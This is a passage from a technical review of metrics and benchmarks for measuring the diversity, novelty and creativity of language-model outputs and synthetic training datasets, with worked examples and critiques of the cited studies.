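| Several kinds of text with scrambled words | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts mixed | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

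Decan correctly gives low scores to noise and paraphrases. But it ranks scrambled text above coherent text, and the mixture highest, so its coherence term only partly corrects for incoherence. With the older, weaker GPT-2, the scrambled set ranked below the coherent one, but the mixture still ranked highest.

The formula helps explain this. If the texts don't help the model predict one another, $a_n$ equals $\bar{h}$ and the score is $\bar{h} \times 2^{-\bar{h}}$. That expression rises until $\bar{h}$ reaches 1.44 bits per byte, where it equals 0.53, and then falls. Unrelated texts at 0.8 bits per byte would score 0.46. A set of odd texts can therefore score higher than a set of ordinary ones even if both are equally free of repetition.

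Scores are comparable only if they use the same base model and the same number of texts. As $n$ grows, the model learns more about the set and $a_n$ keeps falling, even for varied texts. Khoriaty and colleagues suggest plotting the surprise at every position, because the shape of the curve shows how quickly the set becomes predictable.

Khoriaty and colleagues also ran Decan on Tevet and Berant's human-written sets, where the task is to separate sets with high and low diversity using a single cut-off. Decan's best accuracy on the largest collection was 84.6%, compared with 89.7% for an embedding score. It trailed the embedding score on all nine tasks, by 3 to 17 percentage points. On the dialogue sets with varied content, its correlation with the intended diversity was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the confidence variant of NLI diversity. These results may overstate how well Decan works, because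 Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how it did on this benchmark.

They had settled the formula before their other main test, which followed OLMo-2-7B through post-training. They sampled ten answers per prompt at each stage and cut them to equal length. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.29 after preference tuning and 0.28 after reinforcement learning. EAD and an embedding score also detected the loss of diversity, so the test supports Decan but doesn't show that it detects anything missed by scores that need less compute. The test also left out 111 of the original 300 prompts because some of their answers were shorter than 50 bytes. This excluded requests for a name or a number, where repetition is easiest to see.

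## Novelty and creativity benchmarks

The methods described so far can score any set of texts. Benchmarks for novelty and creativity also fix the prompts, so that researchers can compare models on the same tasks. Some count how many different answers a model gives to a prompt, some check whether a text's wording already exists elsewhere, and some test whether an idea is both original and useful. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, it might give twenty different answers that are all clichés, or propose an original plan that is useless.

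### NoveltyBench

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently. They wrote 100 themselves, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that allow varied answers, and its decisions matched human labels in 85 of 100 cases.

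Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names is therefore equivalent to the original. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. They report its accuracy on the other 100 as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. In both places they give an F1 score, which combines false and missed matches, of 0.811. For 100 pairs, only the 79% figure is consistent with that score.

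Each model answers a prompt ten times at temperature 1. The classifier groups the answers as in semantic entropy, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. The number of groups is the count of distinct answers.

Classifier errors keep this count from reaching its minimum of 1. If the classifier missed one match in ten, and its errors were independent, ten answers with the same meaning would form about 1.6 groups on average. The maximum of 10 isn't always the right target, because even ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die give only about 8 different numbers on average.

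A second score, utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes a user who asks for another answer with probability $p = 0.8$ after each one. A repeated answer is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality $u_i$, from 1 to 10. For $k$ answers,

$$U_k = \frac{n_1u_1 + p\,n_2u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}},$$

where $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 otherwise. Ten equivalent answers of quality 8 score 1.8, and ten distinct ones score 8. If there are two groups, the score is 3.2 when the second group appears at the second answer and 2.0 when it appears only at the tenth. The quality scores come from a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer.

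The table shows eight of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but it scored lower on utility than GPT-4o because many of its answers were poor. Zhang and colleagues note that larger models in a family are often less diverse. Gemma fits this pattern, but GPT-4o gave slightly more distinct answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini (2.65). All 20 models date from early 2025 or earlier and are now several generations old.

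To compare models with people, eight of the researchers answered each of the 100 prompts they had written, and three models answered each prompt eight times. The people gave more varied answers. When asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that Zhang and colleagues published.

Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the models to be original helped only slightly. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the people. The models can therefore produce alternatives, but they rarely do so when they generate each answer independently.

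The eight people all work or study at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat the diversity of their answers as an approximate lower bound for people in general. The comparison is also between a group of people and a single model. One person asked eight times for the best car would probably name the same car each time, and it is debatable whether a model should behave like one person or a crowd.

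### Infinity-Chat

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also drew on WildChat to build a larger collection, Infinity-Chat. It has 26,070 open-ended queries, which GPT-4o sorted into overlapping categories. About 58% ask for creative content, 24% for an explanation of a concept and 15% for ideas.

They used 100 of these queries to study repetition, drawing 50 answers per query from each model and measuring the similarity of the answers' embeddings. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. For example, two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

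These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same prompt would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of these pairs answer different prompts. The current version of their paper describes that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from Jiang and colleagues' data. They measured the similarity between pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The typical similarity was 0.70 when they identified these pairs by having a language model label each answer's main idea, and 0.72 when they identified them by clustering embeddings.

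| Answers compared | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 32% |
| Same prompt, all answers from one model | 61% |

The last figure is from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p, a sampling method intended to increase diversity. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but a two- to threefold gap remains. The size of this gap is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues call the 61% a share of pairs, while the chart behind it appears to count prompts by their average similarity. The different-idea pairs also come from 43 models pooled together, not from each model separately.

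Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from the original project. Rivers appeared in 90% of these answers, weaving in 3%, and many rarer images in the rest. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than two equal clusters would be.

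A river may also be the image most people would choose. Neither study has a usable set of human answers to these prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one through crowdsourcing but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Human evidence does exist for other tasks, and *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) cites a study of standard creativity tests in which models' answers resembled one another more than people's did.

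Newer models repeat themselves about as much as older ones did. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 within a model. They then tried five rewordings of the prompt. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure of how many directions their embeddings vary in, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers to the reworded prompt, which makes that count less reliable.

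### Judges and differing tastes

Jiang and colleagues also used Infinity-Chat to test whether automatic judges agree with people whose tastes differ. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They then compared the average human verdicts with the probability a language model assigns to the answer, a reward model's score, and an LLM judge's grade.

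All three matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such models handle equally good alternatives poorly. If so, benchmark quality measures that rely on them, such as NoveltyBench's utility score, could undervalue an unusual answer that people like as much as a common one.

However, some of this drop would occur even if the judges were equally accurate on every answer. Suppose the average human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge reproduces them with independent errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. The judge's correlation with the human ratings is then 0.71. If the ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size. Selecting answers of similar quality narrows the range of ratings in this way. Selecting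 answers that divide the raters may also narrow it, because a mixture of high and low ratings averages out near the middle. Comparing the size of the judges' errors in each group would show whether they are less accurate on the selected answers.

### Novelty relative to existing text

N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not appear in a reference collection, such as a model's training data or a large sample of the web. If the collection contains only street answer A, "The city should close the street to cars," then answer C, which adds "not", has a novelty of 2/8 for 2-grams and 4/6 for 4-grams. Longer n-grams are more likely to be new, and a larger collection contains more matches, so scores can be compared only if they use the same n and the same collection.

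The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from passages on the web. It works as follows:

1. Choose a minimum length $L$, such as five words.
2. Find every run of at least $L$ words in the text that also appears in the web collection. A version of the method also accepts close paraphrases.
3. Calculate the share of words that lie outside all these runs.
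4. Repeat for a range of values of $L$ and add up the shares.

If answer A is the collection, answer C contains one matching run of five words, "close the street to cars", so its share is 4/9 at $L = 5$ and 1 at $L = 6$. Lu and colleagues found that professional writers scored about two-thirds higher than language models on average, and that tuning models towards human preferences lowered their scores.

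Unseen wording doesn't always express a new idea. Answer B, "Banning vehicles from that road is the right move", has the highest possible score against answer A but expresses the same view. A random string of words would also score near the maximum, while a new argument written in familiar phrases could score low. A low score is therefore good evidence of borrowed wording, but a high score is weak evidence that the content is original or good. The index also scores each text separately, so it can't detect repetition across a model's outputs.

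### The Divergent Association Task

Psychologists measure originality with short tests that researchers now give to language models. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), a person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the mean pairwise embedding distance between seven of the valid words in one response, multiplied by 100.

Studies disagree about whether models or people score higher on creativity. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which models outscored people and a much larger one, with 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, in which people scored slightly higher. A third study found that models scored above the human average but below the most creative people.

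A model can score high on the DAT without varying its responses. It could give the same ten unrelated words every time and match a creative person on each attempt. In the third study, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' responses. The test also does not measure usefulness, since a list of nouns has no purpose.

### Suites that also score usefulness

Creativity researchers usually require an idea to be useful or appropriate as well as original. CreativityPrism, a suite covering divergent thinking, creative writing and reasoning, therefore scores quality, novelty and diversity separately, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*.

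LiveIdeaBench gives a model a scientific keyword and asks for a research idea. Language models then grade the ideas on qualities that include originality and feasibility, so usefulness depends on whether the judges expect an idea to work. Nguyen and colleagues used the benchmark's prompts to study debating agents but scored quality with their own judge. With Qwen3-8B, standard debate raised quality from 66.5 to 74.0 out of 100. Creative-MAD had the highest Vendi score but reached only 71.5 for quality, so the best method depends on whether diversity or quality matters more.

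*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three tasks, with 300 problems each. In MacGyver, the model solves a practical problem by using everyday objects in unusual ways. In HypoGen, it writes a scientific line of reasoning, and in BookMIA, a story that connects given opening and closing sentences. At each step of a solution, the model writes ten possible continuations. The benchmark groups these by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups, called semantic entropy. The most probable continuation is then added to the solution. The breadth score is the average semantic entropy over all steps.

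Three language-model agents judge usefulness by discussing the finished solution and deciding whether it meets each criterion. The criteria are feasibility, safety and effectiveness for MacGyver; feasibility, relevance and scientific accuracy for HypoGen; and coherence, realism and plot completion for BookMIA. On 50 MacGyver solutions, the agents agreed with the majority of five people 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% to 84.7% for the individual people. Tan and colleagues did not check the HypoGen verdicts against people because this would have required specialists.

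On MacGyver, average usefulness rose from 0.22 for Vicuna 7B, an older small model, to 0.63 for GPT-4o, while semantic entropy stayed between 1.96 and 2.19 for all 14 models. Tan and colleagues infer that larger and newer models become more useful but not more inventive. But the entropy of ten continuations cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30. The observed scores correspond to effective numbers of 7.1 to 8.9 out of ten, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The grouping method may contribute to these high scores, because two-way entailment tends to put longer texts in separate groups.

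The table shows how semantic entropy correlates with the average cosine similarity of the continuations and with their self-BLEU. The last two measure repetition, so the correlations should be negative.

| Model | MacGyver: cosine | MacGyver: self-BLEU | HypoGen: cosine | HypoGen: self-BLEU | BookMIA: cosine | BookMIA: self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.44 | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.26 | −0.46 |
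| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.46 | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.44 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Tan and colleagues argue that semantic entropy measures diversity because it correlates negatively with cosine similarity. They take its weak correlations with the other scores as evidence that it measures something those scores don't. But weak correlations could equally come from noise, and the model that groups the continuations agreed with people on only 78% of 55 test pairs.

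Three people compared three models' solutions to 50 MacGyver problems and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, between each metric and these choices was 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for cosine similarity and 0.35 for self-BLEU. The people saw five full solutions from each model, but the 0.56 comes from a version of semantic entropy that follows only one. A version that follows all five scored 0.48, so the advantage over cosine similarity depends on how the entropy is calculated.

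### A decline over three years

Patel and colleagues asked whether models from different companies are becoming more alike. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the 100 Infinity-Chat queries and on ten prompts from the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of an object such as a shoe. Each model answered each prompt once. They grouped the models by release date into nine periods and measured the MiniLM embedding distance between answers from different companies' models within each period.

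On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On Infinity-Chat, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the decline since 2025. To check that no single model caused the trend, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, choosing one model at random from each company in each period. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

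That check varies the models but not the prompts, so it can't show whether the larger decline would also appear with objects other than the ten tested. Each Alternate Uses embedding covers a model's whole list of uses, so if newer models write longer lists or format them in the same way, the embeddings could move closer together even if the ideas did not. MiniLM also cuts off long texts, so it may miss uses near the end. Patel and colleagues did not control for length and leave this to future work.

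The Infinity-Chat result covers more kinds of request, but not all of them are creative. Explanations of a concept, for example, may converge because more models get the concept right. Separating the results by type of query would help to test this, but Patel and colleagues did not do so.

The study shows that answers from different companies have become more similar on these prompts and with this embedding. This is a narrower claim than its conclusion that models are becoming less creative. Because the study uses one answer per prompt, it can't measure how much a single model repeats itself, and it doesn't score originality or usefulness.

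## Measuring a whole synthetic dataset

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote. Such a dataset can hold thousands or millions of examples, and measuring its diversity raises problems that hardly matter for a set of ten answers to one prompt.

A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, so a score that compares every text with every other takes too much computation to be practical, even if it doesn't require eigenvalues.

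Each example has parts that can vary separately. A dataset can contain thousands of different questions whose answers all follow one pattern. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, advise scoring only the part whose variety affects the trained model. In a set of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", that part is the review. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, divide examples more finely. Their data is for training models to turn a request into a command for other software, and they vary the wording of the request separately from the values in the command. If they varied only the wording, a model that writes questions about share prices might keep choosing Apple.

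A developer measuring a whole dataset wants to know whether its diversity score predicts what a model will learn from the data. Testing this means building many datasets, training a model on each, and comparing the diversity scores with the models' performance. The datasets should be alike in size, text length and quality, because differences in any of these could explain a correlation between diversity and performance.

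### DCScore

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues designed DCScore for synthetic datasets. It treats each text as its own class and measures how clearly the text stands out from the rest. No classifier needs training:

1. Turn each text into an embedding.
2. Compute the similarity $K_{ij}$ of every pair of texts, including each text with itself.
3. Convert each row of similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

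$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(K_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

4. Add up the diagonal, $\sum_i P_{ii}$.

The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is the probability that text $i$ is assigned to its own class. It can be close to 1 for a unique text, but if two texts are identical, the probability is divided between their classes. The softmax temperature $\tau$, which is unrelated to the sampling temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

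Suppose a dataset has two paraphrases with similarity 0.9 and a third text with similarity 0 to both. At $\tau = 0.1$, each paraphrase has a diagonal entry of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{9}+e^{0})$, or 0.73.

| $\tau$ | Each paraphrase | Third text | DCScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The Vendi score of this set is 2.16. DCScore can come out on either side of that figure, depending on $\tau$.

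Zhu, Zhang and colleagues claim that DCScore satisfies four axioms from Leinster and Cobbold. The score ranges from 1 for identical texts to $n$ for $n$ distinct ones. Merging a dataset with an exact copy of itself or reordering its texts leaves the score unchanged. Adding a text that resembles the existing ones yields a lower score than adding one that doesn't.

The first axiom holds only if the softmax is sharp enough, because the proof assumes that every distinct text has a diagonal entry of 1. With cosine similarity and $\tau = 1$, the settings given in the paper's appendix, ten wholly unrelated texts would score only 2.3, yet the paper reports scores close to 10 for sets of ten answers. The experiments probably used plain inner products, which can be far larger than 1, because the inner-product scores in the paper's kernel comparison are identical to its main results. Anyone reimplementing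 DCScore should check this, because the two kernels give very different scales.

With a sharp softmax, the score also doesn't depend on how evenly the texts are divided among distinct answers. In a group of $m$ identical texts, each has a diagonal entry of $1/m$, so the group adds 1 to the total whatever its size. Eleven copies of one answer and one copy of another score 2, the same as six copies of each. The Vendi score is 1.33 for the first set and 2 for the second.

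DCScore still compares every pair, so its computation grows with the square of the number of texts. It avoids the Vendi score's eigenvalue step, which makes it faster with a Gaussian kernel. For 64,000 short texts, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449. With inner products, the Vendi score can use the smaller matrix built from the embeddings, and it took 76 seconds while DCScore took 112.

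The main test used datasets generated by Llama 2 models at 21 sampling temperatures. Across eight combinations of model, task and prompt, DCScore's rank correlation with temperature was at least 0.98. But the Vendi score did equally well, and distinct-n with 5-grams reached at least 0.97, so the test hardly separates the measures. The test also scored ten answers to one prompt at a time and averaged the results, whereas DCScore is meant to score a whole dataset.

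Three people also compared small sets of texts generated at six temperatures. DCScore's correlation with their rankings was 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the task and prompt. The sampling temperature alone had a higher correlation in every case, at 0.92 to 0.98.

To examine how DCScore relates to training results, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews generated at three temperatures. When the generation prompts contained no examples, DCScore rose from 482 to 1,745 to 2,082, and accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.7% to 90.4%. When the prompts contained examples, the most diverse dataset at first produced a worse classifier than the middle one, and a better one only after longer training. Three datasets are too few to establish a correlation. The test reviews also came from all three datasets, which puts a classifier trained on the least diverse one at a disadvantage.

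### NovelSum and cluster-based scores

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025), Yang, Nan and colleagues ran a much larger test. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 instructions and responses, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each, and had GPT-4 grade the resulting models on two chat benchmarks. They repeated the test on Qwen-2.5-7B with 25 datasets.

Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up a novelty value for each text:

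$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{r_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_j}\;d_{ij}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the embedding distance, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 for the nearest neighbour of text $i$, 2 for the next, and so on, so near neighbours count most. If a text has neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.8, the plain sum is 0.9, while the weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.8/2 = 0.5. The factor $\sigma_j$ is larger where the source data is dense. It increases distances in fields such as mathematics and code, where a model may still learn different things from texts with similar embeddings.

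The table gives the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations with model performance.

| Measure | Llama, 53 datasets | Qwen, 25 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sum of pairwise cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |

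Cluster entropy measures how evenly a dataset draws from clusters of the full source data. It takes much less computation than comparing all pairs, but it does not detect repetition within a cluster.

Yang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and removed short texts, which they had found to be of low quality. Quality is still a confound because some datasets came from different sources, such as Dolly, in which a company's employees wrote the responses. Other datasets consisted mostly of duplicates, and one had only 100 unique examples among 10,000. These extreme cases raise the correlation with performance for any measure that detects them. Among the five methods that selected examples from the same source without deliberate duplication, the rank correlation between average NovelSum and average performance is 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. These results are still encouraging,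 although each correlation is based on only five points.

The result also depends on NovelSum's settings. Squaring the rank weights lowers the Llama correlation from 0.97 to 0.81, below that of cluster inertia. The comparison of settings used the Llama datasets, so the Qwen result is the more independent check.

Using the measure to choose data provides stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues built a dataset by repeatedly adding the example with the highest novelty. A Llama model trained on this dataset scored 78.1 on AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks, compared with 75.5 for random selection.

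A language model can also form the clusters. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and its Impact on Training* (2024) introduces one such measure, LLM Cluster-agent, and reports that higher scores correlated with better performance in models trained on the data, particularly after fine-tuning. Most of these models had 1.4 billion parameters or fewer. The choice of generating model, the prompt template and the share of real text all affected both diversity and performance. The effect of diversity itself is therefore hard to isolate, since a better generating model might write text that is both more varied and more accurate.

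### Comparing examples by their effect on a model

Two math problems can be far apart in embedding space because one is about trains and the other about water tanks, even if a model learns the same method from both. Some measures therefore represent data by its effect on a model's parameters.

The Task2Vec diversity coefficient measures a dataset's diversity as the average distance between batches of its data. Task2Vec represents each batch by how sensitive a fixed "probe" network's predictions are to changes in each parameter. The coefficient therefore depends on the probe. In *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023), the same image data scored 0.188 with a smaller network and 0.161 with a larger one.

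*Beyond Scale* (2023) reports that models trained on text with a higher diversity coefficient had lower prediction error on varied web text, and calls the relationship causal. However, its training sets include patents, which differ from web text in subject and style as well as diversity, so a closer match between training and test text could also have lowered the error.

In *MetaSynth*, Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to check synthetic documents about finance. In their method, one language model directs several others, which write, summarise and compare documents. The comparison keeps document lengths similar.

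| Source | Task2Vec coefficient | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt template | 0.158 | 3.67 |
| MetaSynth, starting from documents | 0.179 | 3.15 |
| Wikipedia | 0.189 | 2.61 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.212 | 2.74 |

A higher coefficient and a lower compression ratio indicate more diversity. By both measures, MetaSynth's data is more diverse than the template's, but the two measures rank Wikipedia and Common Crawl in opposite orders. Further training on 25 million tokens from MetaSynth improved Mistral-7B by up to 4.08% in finance and 13.75% in biomedicine, while an equal mixture of template data and real text brought no gain. MetaSynth also revises its drafts, so better quality may explain part of the difference.

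### The gradient-based Vendi score

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, compare individual examples by their gradients. An example's gradient records how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on it. If two examples' gradients point the same way, a training step on one also reduces the error on the other. The measure, G-Vendi, works as follows:

1. Give a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, each prompt and response, and compute the gradient of its error on the response.
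2. Scale each gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Use a random projection to compress it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving similarities.
4. Compute the Vendi score of the results.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples. With 1,024 numbers per example, the score can't exceed 1,024, although Jung and colleagues call it unbounded.

For the test, they had one model write 1.5 million examples for mathematics and as many for natural language inference (NLI). They drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes, from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and trained a model on each. Performance is the average accuracy on seven unfamiliar benchmarks, relative to that of a model trained on all the data. The table gives the Spearman correlations, each computed on only part of the 300 subsets.

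| Measure | Mathematics | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2-gram entropy | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

The second measure uses a language model to list the skills each problem requires. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and its correlation is positive on one task and negative on the other.

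Using one generating process for each task controls quality better than mixing sources, though subsets may still differ in difficulty or share of wrong answers. Diversity mattered most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where 10,000 diverse examples often beat 100,000 less diverse ones. Dataset size mattered more on tests resembling the training data.

In a further experiment, Jung and colleagues separated methods from topics by generating one dataset from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The table compares subsets of 10,000 examples.

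| Dataset | Benchmark performance | G-Vendi | Vendi score of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many problems, few personas | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Few problems, many personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The dataset that produced the worse model has the better embedding score. Personas changed the setting and phrasing of the problems more than the reasoning they required.

G-Vendi depends somewhat on the small model that supplies the gradients. Replacing it with the base version of the same model lowered the correlation with performance from 0.90 to 0.77, while a small Llama model gave 0.91.

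Jung and colleagues then used gradients to guide data generation, keeping only new examples that fell into sparsely filled clusters. Performance kept improving beyond 100,000 examples, while adding data from ordinary prompts or personas stopped helping at roughly 50,000 to 100,000.

### Data from several source models

A simpler way to diversify a dataset is to have several models write it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this by collecting responses to Dolly's questions from Llama models alone and from groups of four models that included a Llama. They then fine-tuned Llama models on each dataset and on the original human responses.

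The human responses scored as more diverse than the synthetic ones, with a self-BLEU of about 0.11 against 0.20. Their mean pairwise distance was only slightly higher, at 0.97 against 0.95. Length complicates the self-BLEU comparison, because the synthetic responses were about three times as long. Plotting vocabulary size against total word count avoids much of this problem, and the human vocabulary grew faster there too.

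Schaffelder and Gatt measured how well the original Llama predicted the fine-tuned models' responses. Higher perplexity means that the responses are further from what the original model would be likely to generate.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One source | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Several sources | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Human | 2.68 | 2.41 |

The synthetic data in each column came from models about the same size as the one being tuned. Tuning on data from one source made the model's responses more predictable, while data from several sources made them less predictable. Predicting unseen human responses is a more informative test, because unpredictable responses can also be wrong or odd. Models tuned on several sources did better on this test than models tuned on one source and the original Llama.

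The comparison changes which models wrote the data as well as how many. The single-source models were trained on output from their own model family, and Llama's responses were less lexically diverse on average than the other models'. Replacing Llama's responses with those of one other model could therefore help, even without mixing sources. Fine-tuning Llama on responses from Qwen alone would help to separate the effect of changing the source from the effect of mixing several.

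### LoyalAgent-Bench

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoyalAgent-Bench, an alignment dataset of 10,298 examples for training and testing agents that act for someone else, for instance in a rental negotiation. The agent should not reveal information that the other side could exploit or let manipulative claims sway its decisions.

The dataset has 27 subscenarios about leaks and 15 about manipulation. Huang and colleagues report effective numbers of 25.96 and 14.77, so the examples are spread almost evenly across the subscenarios of each type. But the researchers defined the subscenarios themselves, and the effective numbers are calculated as if any two were wholly different. They don't measure how much the subscenarios differ from one another or how much the examples vary within each.

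The paper also counts 81 attack types and states that none exceeds 5% of the records. Only six of these concern leaks, yet leak examples make up 65% of the training data. Six types at 5% each could cover at most 30%, so the statement can be true only if many leak examples have no attack label.

A self-BLEU of about 0.01 would be good evidence that such a dataset was not made simply by filling in the blanks of a template, because examples made that way share long runs of words. It would be much weaker evidence that the scenarios vary. Huang and colleagues include a step that changes tone, structure and length while preserving meaning, which can lower self-BLEU without adding a new situation. The way self-BLEU was calculated would also matter, since even the human responses to Dolly's wide range of questions scored about 0.11.

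Varied wording also doesn't show that a dataset covers different values. The leak examples share the premise that an agent should protect the person it acts for, and each manipulation example has one correct decision. A dataset could vary its settings and tactics widely but present only one view of loyalty. Checking for this would require labeling what the agent withholds, from whom, and which competing duties it faces, such as fairness to the other side.

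## Why measures rank the same models differently

Two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders because they respond to different changes in the text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) varied one aspect of a set of texts at a time and checked which scores changed.

### Varying temperature or content

Stasaski and Hearst tested NLI diversity on the dialogue replies from these experiments, which also covered story endings and continuations of three-word prompts. In one test, language models wrote the responses at sampling temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five responses with different content, then rephrased one of them five times to make a set with a single meaning.

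Sets with different content still tend to differ more in wording than sets of paraphrases. Tevet and Berant therefore also selected sets from a larger collection so that distinct-n did not correlate with content. The table shows Spearman correlations with temperature or content level, averaged over the three tasks. The human raters scored each set from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Temperature | Content | Content, wording matched |
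|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

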